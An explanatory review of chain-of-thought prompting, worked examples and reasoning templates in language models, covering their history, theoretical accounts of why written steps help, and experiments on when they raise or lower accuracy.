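# Teaching language models to reason with worked examples and reasoning templates, and where this fails

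## What worked examples and reasoning templates are

A language model is a program that continues text, so if the text ends with a problem, the model can continue with an answer. Since 2021, researchers have tried to improve these answers by getting the model to write out intermediate steps first. One way is to show it worked examples, which are solved problems with the steps written out. Another is to give it a reasoning template, a fixed form that sets which parts the reasoning must contain and their order, with blanks to fill in for each problem. People also train models on large collections of worked solutions. The steps a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought. A single chain of thought is called a reasoning trace, whether a model has just written it or a developer uses it as training data.

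Written steps can make a model more accurate without teaching it the procedure they describe, for instance by bringing out a skill it already had. Whether the steps raise accuracy is therefore a separate question from whether the model has learned the procedure, though the two are easy to confuse.

### How a prompt differs from training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so each token in an answer takes one run. Because the model's output becomes part of its input, the model can use a step it has written when computing the probabilities for every later token.

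The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on selected examples, such as solved algebra problems. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

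A prompt is the text that a user supplies for the model to continue, and it can hold instructions, examples or both. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. Prompting does not change the model's weights. As a result, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*, whatever a model picks up from the examples in a prompt is gone by the next call unless the user sends them again.

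### One small task in three forms

Take the last letters of "Craig" and "Alice" and join them. The answer is "ge". The example comes from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, and it is small enough to show exactly what each kind of help adds to a prompt. Suppose a user wants the model to do the same for "Brenda Scott", where the right answer is "at". The user could put any of these texts in front of the new problem:

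| Kind of help | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Answer-only example | Join the last letters of the words in "Craig Alice". The answer is ge. |
| Worked example | Join the last letters of the words in "Craig Alice". The last letter of "Craig" is g. The last letter of "Alice" is e. Joining them gives ge. The answer is ge. |
| Reasoning template | Fill in this form. The last letter of the first word is ___. The last letter of the second word is ___. Joining them gives ___. The answer is ___. |

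The answer-only example gives the result without the steps that lead to it. The worked example shows the steps applied to one pair of names. The template lists the steps without applying them, so the prompt need not contain a solved problem.

Neither the worked example nor the template shows what to do with a third word. A person would assume the pattern continues, but one has to test whether a model continues it correctly.

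### Where the method came from

The idea of having a large language model write out its working goes back to *Show Your Work* by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), who called the space for the working a scratchpad. For the sum 29 + 57, the training text added one column at a time, as taught in school: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0, so the answer is 86. They fine-tuned models on sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. On these longer sums, models trained with the working did better the larger they were, while models trained without it failed completely.

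They also tried the scratchpad in a prompt with four examples. A model with 137 billion parameters (weights) evaluated 8.8% of a set of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it wrote out each term first. Writing out the terms also raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the task from 31.8% to 50.7%. But when Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 374 real Python programming tasks, its accuracy at predicting the programs' output was 5% with a written trace and 10% without one.

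In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight worked examples in ordinary English and put them in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B rose from 17.9% with answer-only examples to 56.9% with worked ones. On the letter-joining task, which comes from the same paper, PaLM's accuracy rose from 7.6% to about 99% for two-word names, with lower scores on longer lists. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the two-word version demands little, because the examples already supply a perfect solution structure and the model only has to repeat it with new symbols. They also left open whether the network was "reasoning".

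Later work showed that a model could do much of this without examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 0.2% to 57.6% on four-word letter joining. The wording mattered a good deal. On MultiArith, "Let's think" reached 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below the score with no added text.

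Kojima and colleagues also call their prompt a template, but it is only a slot for the question followed by a fixed trigger sentence. Unlike a reasoning template, it prescribes no steps.

These figures all come from models that are now several generations old, and some of the limits found then no longer hold. In 2022, worked examples helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent but nonsensical reasoning. Open models with 7 billion parameters now write useful chains of thought.

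### From a prompting trick to a trained habit

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a reinforcement learning process that trains the model to use its chain of thought productively. Models like o1 are called reasoning models. They have been trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer, so users don't have to ask for the steps or give examples of them. Some developers also fine-tune models on reasoning traces.

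Researchers now agree that reasoning models get more answers right, but they still disagree about what the models have learned. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the unit distance problem, in May 2026. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the three researchers behind the "Craig Alice" example, told the magazine that most of the time the models are probably not learning the algorithm behind a reasoning process. He thinks they retrieve text that approximately fits from a vast number of training examples, and that writing out steps makes them more likely to retrieve the right text. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI answered that well-known negative results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. His point is a fair warning about old evidence, but it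 does not explain what newer models learn, and companies keep the raw chains of thought of their strongest models private.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching a procedure

That argument relies on a distinction that applies equally to prompts and training. A worked example may elicit an ability the model already has, or it may teach the model a procedure it could not carry out before.

Early results suggest that much of the gain from these prompts comes from eliciting abilities the model already has. On MultiArith, adding "Let's think step by step", which contains no arithmetic and no method, raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight full worked examples raised it to 93.0%, so the sentence alone produced about four fifths of that gain. The remaining fifth includes anything the examples taught about solving word problems and anything they conveyed about the format of the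 answer.

Much more recent evidence supports this. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of the response from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model. The first token was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was the word "Okay". The model wrote the rest. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. Longer answers alone do not explain the increase, because some other openings produced responses about twice as long but scored below the model with no fixed opening.

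The probability of a whole response splits into two parts:

*p*(opening, rest | problem) = *p*(opening | problem) × *p*(rest | problem, opening)

Setting the opening of a response does not change how the model continues from it. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how the response began. It raised the probability of the useful opening from 0.14 to 0.65, but after the first couple of tokens, the base model and the trained model made similar predictions from the same text.

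"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the data from a late stage of Olmo's training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the fixed opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, and the retrained model scored 17% when told to "Think duck duck goose" and 15% when told to "Think step by step". The phrase works because of the text that appeared near it in training. A model can therefore be taught to reason during training and later be prompted to use that reasoning. A two-token opening elicits reasoning the model has already learned, and Olmo's training data was full of worked reasoning.

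Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical version of the eliciting view in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*. They model each training document as the product of a hidden task. A prompt leaves some doubt about which task its author has in mind, and examples reduce that doubt. In their analysis, written steps also break a hard problem into sub-tasks that the model mastered in pretraining. The combination of sub-tasks may still be new to the model, which blurs the line between eliciting and teaching.

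The dispute over reinforcement learning is also about whether training adds new abilities or draws out existing ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right after it. Given 64 tries at each problem, the model from before training solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single try was 23.5%, which looks like more than luck. The same paper finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by strengthening simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions it never produced before. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), treats the question as unresolved and suggests that the answer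 depends on the task. Training helps the model choose better among solutions when the base model already succeeds sometimes, and may produce new abilities on tasks near the limit of what it can do. That seems the most reasonable reading for now, though the experiments behind it use models far smaller than the leading ones.

### How a test can tell them apart

If the model correctly answers "at" for "Brenda Scott" after seeing the earlier prompt, which works out "Craig Alice" in full, it may have learned the procedure from the example. It may already have been able to join letters and needed only a cue to write the steps. Or it may have copied the example's sentences and swapped in new letters, which works only for two words. Testing more two-word names can't distinguish these explanations, because those problems are in distribution, meaning that they resemble the examples. The tester needs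 problems that are out of distribution, and has to specify how they differ from the examples.

Researchers vary three things:

- **More steps.** The model gets "Craig Alice Brenda Scott", or a list of twenty names. The procedure is unchanged and only runs for longer. Success here is length generalization.
- **A more general problem.** The question now names which letter to take from each word, so that "last letters" is only one case among many. The model has to adapt the procedure and cannot simply repeat it.
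- **A new kind of task.** The examples show letter joining and the problem is about, say, arithmetic. The particular procedure is useless here, and all that could carry over is something broader, such as the habit of working in steps.

In an early test of worked examples on a different kind of task, Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 examples from a multiple-choice quiz on everyday knowledge, then tested it on MultiArith's word problems. It scored 27.0%, compared with 17.7% when given only the question, 78.7% with "Let's think step by step" and no examples, and 88.2% with worked arithmetic examples. The quiz examples helped, but the model could evidently do far better on these problems.

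Results on problems unlike the examples also need careful interpretation. A model that has the right procedure can still make mistakes carrying it out. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a fifty-step problem without an error only about 60% of the time. A model may also solve an unfamiliar problem because it could already do so before it was given any examples. The evidence that the examples taught the model the procedure is strongest when the model fails without them, succeeds with them, and keeps succeeding as the problems become less like the examples.

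## Why writing out steps helps, and on which tasks

A model that answers immediately may fail because the problem needs more computation than it can do in a single pass, because two facts it needs never appeared together in its training data, or because the prompt leaves the task unclear. Writing out steps can help in each case, and a different theory explains why. The theories are compatible, but they predict gains on different tasks and have different implications for whether a worked example can teach the model anything new.

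### A fixed amount of computation per token

Almost all large language models are transformers, which produce each new token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layer below it computed, and it processes all positions in the text in parallel. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

Suppose a coin starts heads up, a hundred people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and a model has to work out which side is up at the end. If the model writes down the side after each person, it only has to combine the last side it wrote with one more action. The model runs through its layers again for each token, so the number of operations it can do in sequence grows with the number of people.

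Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. For an input of length *n*, CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens before its answer. They proved that

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

The left half means that whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in *t* steps, some transformer can do by writing about *t* tokens. The right half means that a transformer writing *t* tokens can't solve problems that need much more than *t* cells of memory. What the model gains depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input:

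| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and no practical example is known |
| In proportion to *n* | Anything that means tracking a fixed set of states, such as the coin's two sides |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

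The coin is an easy case because only the number of flips matters, and a model can count them in parallel and check whether the total is odd. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that one pass can do this for long inputs if the number of bits the network uses to store each number grows with the logarithm of the input length, but eventually fails if the number of bits is fixed. In their experiments, a single layer was enough when the precision grew this way.

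Tracking five cups in a row is harder because each move rearranges them and the order of the moves matters, so counting doesn't help. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can track the cups by writing a number of tokens proportional to the number of moves. Without written steps, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for every number of moves if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow slowly with the input. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but this was an unproved assumption in these papers.

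They also ran a control, because worked solutions give a model both extra information during training and extra computation when it answers, and either could explain the benefit. They trained some small transformers to predict the correct partial result at every position of the input, but didn't let them read those results back. These models got the same information as the ones that wrote steps. On the cups task, their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing, while the models that wrote the steps solved it.

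Arithmetic has the same structure. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied expressions with brackets and the four basic operations, using whole numbers modulo a prime. Under the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, they proved that for any fixed number of layers and any limit on width that grows polynomially with expression length, there is a length at which no transformer within those limits can evaluate every expression directly. A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can handle any length if it rewrites the expression after each operation. They also trained small transformers on this and similar tasks. Models trained to answer directly were mostly less than 60% accurate, while models trained on the steps learned the tasks and did well on inputs longer than those in training.

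These proofs concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show the length at which a real model starts to need written steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a version of the cups problem with 60 possible arrangements. Without written steps, a two-layer transformer could follow about the first 8 moves, a four-layer one about 30 and an eight-layer one about 110.

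With written steps, the small transformers in He and colleagues' study solved problems of every length tested, up to 128 moves, with 100% accuracy. Replacing the steps with meaningless text cut accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Meaningless filler tokens do help on some other tasks, but they only add parallel computation within a single pass. On a related problem that can be solved in one pass, models trained without steps still reached only 25%, because training didn't find the one-pass solution. Written steps can therefore help even when the theory doesn't require them.

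Larger models show a similar pattern in plain language, though they are much less reliable. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, the problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. It was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With its chain of thought erased, it never scored above 3%. Past eight rotations it scored at most 7.5% even with the full chain, so having room for the computation evidently doesn't guarantee that a model does it correctly.

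They then erased the chains of four open reasoning models on MATH-500, and accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still answered between 13% and 33% of the problems correctly, and the largest model scored highest. The drop is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of these problems a single pass could solve in principle, and a model trained to rely on its chain may do worse without it than a model trained to answer directly.

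### Joining facts that training text keeps apart

Writing out a step makes some questions easier even when they need very little computation. *Why think step by step?* (2023) uses the climate of France as an example. A model might answer directly, but it will probably do better if it first writes that the capital of France is Paris and then that Paris has an oceanic climate.

The explanation lies in what tends to appear together. People see and hear what is near them in time and space, and documents likewise stay close to one topic. A page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes its weather, but few pages may mention the country and the climate together. If the climate depends on the country only through the capital, then

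*p*(climate | country) = Σ *p*(capital | country) × *p*(climate | capital)

where the sum runs over possible capitals. Training gives the model good estimates of both probabilities on the right, because it has seen many examples of each pair. It has seen few examples of the pair on the left. Writing "Paris" lets it use the two good estimates in turn and avoid the poor one. Jiao and colleagues describe the paper as proving that such steps can bring a model's output much closer to the true distribution.

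Unlike the account based on computation, this one predicts that a model with many more layers would still lack the link between country and climate. It also predicts that writing out steps would stop helping if the two often appeared together in training, even for a model with few layers. Under this account, the model can reach a conclusion that no training document contains, but only if it has already learned every link in the chain.

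### Working out which task is meant

Neither account requires worked examples in the prompt, because a model could write out the steps without them. Examples also show which task the user has in mind. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the rule "double the country's telephone code". The answer-only example "The US = 2" fits many rules, but adding the step "The US has area code 1" rules out most of them. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer for Japan, 162, when its examples included the steps and failed when they didn't.

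In their model, as in that of Jiao and colleagues, the task is a hidden variable, and the language model weighs up the possible tasks given the examples. The error is the distance between the model's probabilities for the final answer and the correct ones. With *n* worked examples, they prove that with high probability

error ≤ *C* × e^(−λ*n*) + pretraining error

The number λ measures how much worked solutions to the intended task differ from solutions to any other task that would give different answers. Each independent example multiplies the odds of a wrong task by a factor of about e^(−λ) or less, so the first term falls exponentially with the number of examples. If λ is 0.5, ten examples shrink that term to less than 1% of its original size. The constant *C* is larger for solutions with more steps and smaller for tasks that were common in pretraining.

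The pretraining error doesn't depend on *n*, the number of examples in the prompt, so adding examples won't repair a sub-skill the model learned badly. The proof also requires that pretraining covered the task, so it can show that examples help the model select a procedure it saw in pretraining, but not that they teach it a new one.

Other assumptions are less realistic. Hu and colleagues assume that the model was pretrained on documents that each contain a series of worked solutions to a single task, with the same structure as the prompt. Jiao and colleagues object that this may hide how step-by-step reasoning arises from ordinary text, which is what needs explaining.

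Steps in the examples help on average in this model, but they can hurt on a particular task. To show this, Hu and colleagues made up equations in which each city name stands for the city's longitude. "Paris + Beijing" is 118, because the longitudes are 2 and 116. They gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, ten examples and then 200 new equations. It got 59.5% right when the examples gave only answers and 81.5% when they also listed the longitudes. When the examples instead contained true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations, it got 2.5%, presumably because it copied the kind of step it saw. Adding useful steps to the irrelevant facts brought accuracy back up to 66% in one version and 80% in another.

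### When training on steps saves data

In training, too, a developer who fine-tunes a model on solved problems can include the steps or only the answers. Learning theorists ask how many problems each choice requires. In their usual set-up, an unknown rule generates one token at a time, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees either the whole chain or just the last token, and must find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new problems.

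*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that a learner who sees the steps needs a number of problems that depends on the complexity of the one-token rule and not on the length of the chain. For a learner who sees only answers, the number often has to grow with the length. The advantage has a limit, though. For chains of *M* binary tokens, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that

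*m*(answers only, ε) ≤ (40*M*/ε) × (1 + *m*(steps, ε/24))

where *m* is the number of training problems needed. In words, if a learner can succeed with the steps, it can also succeed without them, given more problems by a factor of order *M*/ε and a stricter error target for the learner with steps. For a chain of 100 tokens and an error rate of 10%, the factor in front is 40,000, so this is a loose guarantee.

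The guarantee also covers only how much data the learner needs, not how much computation. The proof has the learner try every possible chain for every problem in a sample, which quickly becomes impossible in practice. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that even when the rule is a simple linear classifier, learning from feedback on answers alone can face a computational barrier that feedback on steps removes. In small simulations in *CoT Information* (2025), learners that saw the steps needed between 100 and 1,000 times fewer examples than learners that saw only the answers.

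Writing out steps doesn't make the underlying rule simpler. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) notes that learning from steps is still at least as hard as ordinary classification with many labels. These analyses also assume that the steps in the training data come from a single rule of a known type. People skip steps and switch methods when they write solutions, so the benefit could be much smaller in practice.

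Training traces are also finite, and a model may have to continue past the longest one it saw. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyzed this in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The task is to fit a linear formula to data points, and each trace shows *K* rounds of gradient descent, a method that improves the formula's weights a little at a time. For problems with *D* weights, *M* training tasks and *L* data points per task, a very simple attention model learns the correct update rule when

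*M*(*K* − 1)/*D* > max(1, *D*/*L*)

If each task has plenty of data points, learning a formula with 100 weights takes roughly 100 tasks with two-step traces, or 50 tasks with three-step traces. Longer traces can make up for having fewer different tasks, as long as the extra steps give the model new information. Once the model has trained on enough tasks and steps, it continues correctly beyond the length of its training traces, a small but clear example of length generalization.

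Below the threshold, more training traces can increase the model's error. When each task has fewer data points than weights, a model trained on very few traces adds nearly the same correction at every step, and its squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. With somewhat more traces, it learns to build on its own previous estimate, but incorrectly, and the error grows exponentially. With still more traces, the error levels off and the model learns the correct rule. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without duplicates, where "sort" and "remove duplicates, then sort" give identical results. They saw the same rise and fall in error in small attention models without the simplifications. Nobody has shown that large language models follow this formula.

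### When extra steps add error

Each step gives even a well-trained model another chance to make a mistake, which then changes what it does in the next step. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates this risk from the benefit of writing out steps. It treats a chain of thought as a series of smaller questions, each depending on the earlier questions and answers. To find 7 × 26, a model computes 7 × 2, then 10 × 14, then 7 × 6, and finally 140 + 42. It may never have trained on products like 7 × 26, but each of these smaller questions is of a familiar type.

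Their main inequality is

total error ≤ mismatch error + final-question error

The final-question error is the error the model still makes when given the correct last question, here 140 + 42. It is small when the steps turn an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. The mismatch error occurs when an earlier slip, such as 7 × 2 = 15, leads the model to the wrong last question.

How fast the mismatch grows depends on two quantities. One is φ, which measures how much the model's answer moves when a question changes slightly. The other is δ, which measures how much the next question moves when earlier questions or answers change. In the main case, slips over *K* steps grow by a factor of

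(1 − (φδ)^(*K*−1)) / (1 − φδ)

or *K* − 1 when φδ is exactly 1. Over 20 steps the factor is about 5 if φδ is 0.8, 19 if it is 1, and 155 if it is 1.2. A procedure that dampens errors can therefore run for a long time, while one that magnifies them fails quickly even if the model is nearly right at each step. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if either quantity has no limit, the mismatch can be as large as the scoring allows, however close the model's individual answers are to the truth.

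The analysis assumes a fixed number of steps, no randomness and a rule, known from the start, for choosing the next question. Real models, however, choose their own steps and can go back to correct them. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why steps help with some problems and hurt with others than for predicting a given model's score.

### Where steps raise accuracy, and where they lower it

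The broadest comparison is *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which combines a survey of published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out steps helped a lot on mathematics and logic and much less on other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, answering directly was almost as accurate as writing steps unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic operations more accurately, though a dedicated solver program did this even better.

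This pattern best fits the computation-based account. The new tests used zero-shot prompts, so the gains can't have come from examples that clarified the task. The small gains on other subjects suggest that joining separate facts plays a minor role on these datasets, although many of their questions may not require it. The models date from 2024 or before, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current models.

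More recent work partly supports the pattern. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorts benchmarks by the kind of computation they seem to need and reports that writing out steps helped only on those it classes as inherently sequential. The sorting involves judgement, because complexity classes describe problems of unlimited size and a benchmark is a fixed list of questions. He and colleagues' theory implies that a single pass can be enough for tasks such as classifying a message or extracting a name from a document, in which case a long chain of thought only adds computation.

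Writing out steps can also lower accuracy. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means, where a second look can correct a wrong literal reading. It hurt on trick questions about the scope of a phrase and on simple physics. The paper's explanation is that the model's first answer was sometimes right, and further reasoning gave the model chances to abandon it.

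*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) similarly reports that longer reasoning went along with more failures on questions about what other people believe or intend. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, so the length itself seems to cause some of the failures, rather than just reflecting harder questions. The models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for a justification. They did better when they had to reason first and then match the result to an option.

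Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, so the practical question is now how many steps are worth having. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point, then falls. On trivial problems, these models can write tens or even hundreds of times more text than ordinary models for very little gain. Users can't always prevent this with a prompt, since some models keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, or even after being given the correct answer.

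## What a model takes from worked examples in its prompt

A worked example shows a model the steps of a solution, what kind of problem to expect, how long a solution should be and how to present the final answer. Any of these could raise accuracy. To separate their effects, researchers change one part of the examples, keep the rest and measure how much of the accuracy gain remains.

### Examples with faulty steps

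Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, distinguished the objects in each step of a worked example from the wording that links them. In arithmetic, the objects are the numbers and equations. In one of their eight examples, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the problem is to find how many are left. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39.

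They then wrote a version with invalid reasoning. It subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to reach 39. They altered all eight examples like this, and seven still ended with the right answer. On 800 GSM8K problems, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% with answer-only examples, 48.5% with correct steps and 39.5% with invalid ones. Invalid steps therefore gave about 73% of the improvement that correct steps gave over answer-only examples.

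The model's steps looked much the same whichever examples it was given, and it did not copy the invalid method. When its answer was right, its reasoning was almost always valid. It can't have learned that reasoning from the invalid examples, so it must already have been able to solve such problems. Wang, Min and colleagues point out that this is also a kind of failure if the examples define the procedure to follow, because the model didn't follow it.

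Other changes did more damage. They shuffled the numbers or the wording within a solution, or replaced them with material that had nothing to do with the question. In one version, the solution to Leah's problem is about Patricia, who wants to donate some of her hair. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for three models from 2022:

| Steps in the examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
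|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers only) | 15.4% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Correct | 48.5% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 51.5% | 64.4% |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8% | 50.4% | 65.8% |
| Wording out of order | 25.8% | 41.9% | 63.9% |
| Both out of order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 64.2% |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5% | 47.2% | 64.6% |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8% | 51.8% | 64.9% |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0% | 16.2% | 64.5% |

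When both the numbers and the wording were irrelevant, text-davinci-002 did worse than with no steps. In 15 of the 20 responses the researchers read, it wrote about something other than the question. Irrelevance may not explain the whole drop, because replacing the numbers also changed the final answers in the examples, such as from 39 to 21 in Leah's problem.

By contrast, altering the steps in the examples hardly changed the score of Flan-PaLM, which Google had already fine-tuned on worked solutions to this kind of problem. The model still needed examples with some steps, since it scored only 21.8% when they gave answers alone. The steps seem to have done little more than prompt the model to write steps of its own.

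Critics objected that such findings came from a few fairly easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. They gave it three examples per task and made the reasoning illogical while keeping the right answers. One example simplifies a logical expression on the grounds that "English does not permit multiple negatives", and another reasons that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today is 11/12/2018. On average, Codex did best with correct examples, almost as well with illogical ones, and worst with examples that gave only the answer.

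They also found logical errors in the published examples for at least three of the tasks. In one, the author replaced −41 with −61 partway through and so wrote that −61 times −3 is 123. Nobody seems to have noticed the errors, presumably because the prompts still worked.

These results don't show that the content of an example is useless. The illogical solution about negatives still states the correct order of operations and works through the expression one piece at a time, so a model could learn a good deal from it. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested only one model and one version of each illogical example.

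Faulty steps can even help when the prompt labels them as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four examples, each with a correct explanation and a wrong one that used the same numbers, shuffled. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% with ordinary worked examples to 79.0%. All five kinds of wrong explanation they tried raised the score, and the best result, 80.2%, came from wrong explanations with irrelevant wording. They suggest that the model learns which mistakes to avoid, but it is hard to see which mistake irrelevant wording would have taught it to avoid.

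### Stronger models and the format of the answer

Newer models write out reasoning steps without being shown examples, so examples add less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and several other open models, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

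At first, examples seemed to help on GSM8K. But widely used scoring software took the last number in a response as the answer, even if the model had boxed a different one. In one case, the model correctly boxed 6, but the software picked out 12 and marked the response wrong. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected this, prompts without examples scored higher than prompts with them. The examples had mainly taught the models to finish in a way the software could read. Under the faulty scoring, even examples with the question and solution blanked out raised scores somewhat, as long as they kept the phrase "So the answer is".

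Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured how large this effect can be. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with solved problems from GSM8K, where each solution ends with four hash signs and the answer. They scored the same responses with a strict script that looked for the hash signs and with a more forgiving method that asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number.

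| Worked examples | Strict script | Restated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The model scores much higher with more examples when the strict script grades its answers, but under the other grading method its score falls slightly from the 88.6% it got with no examples.

Counting missing answers as wrong can also make examples look harmful. *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, a 2026 test using questions about dates and clock times, reports that GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 76.6% with two examples to 67.8% with eight. But the paper counted missing answers as wrong, and the 500 questions produced 478 answers with two examples and only 412 with eight. Among the questions with an answer, accuracy works out to about 80% with two examples and 82% with eight, so the fall may only reflect the scoring.

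With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues damaged the examples much as earlier researchers had. They replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word with "XXX". In most cases accuracy barely changed, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. They concluded that strong models largely ignore worked examples in mathematics.

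Llama-3.1-8B scored almost the same on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but many of the problems it got wrong were different. It failed 91 problems under both prompts, another 92 only without examples and another 91 only with them. The examples evidently changed what the model wrote, but they fixed about as many answers as they broke. Almost any change to a prompt can do this, so the result isn't evidence that the model learned from the examples.

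Three weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, still gained from examples after the correction, when answer format could no longer explain the gain. Cheng and colleagues think the examples supplied steps these models struggled to produce themselves. On the questions about dates and times, Gemma-2-9B, a model from 2024, scored 12.0% with no examples and 41.4% with eight.

Base models also still use examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, finds that longer worked examples generally raise base models' scores on MATH-500. But on harder problems, examples can limit how long a model reasons, so the developers left them out for those problems. Two other recent models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did substantially worse without examples.

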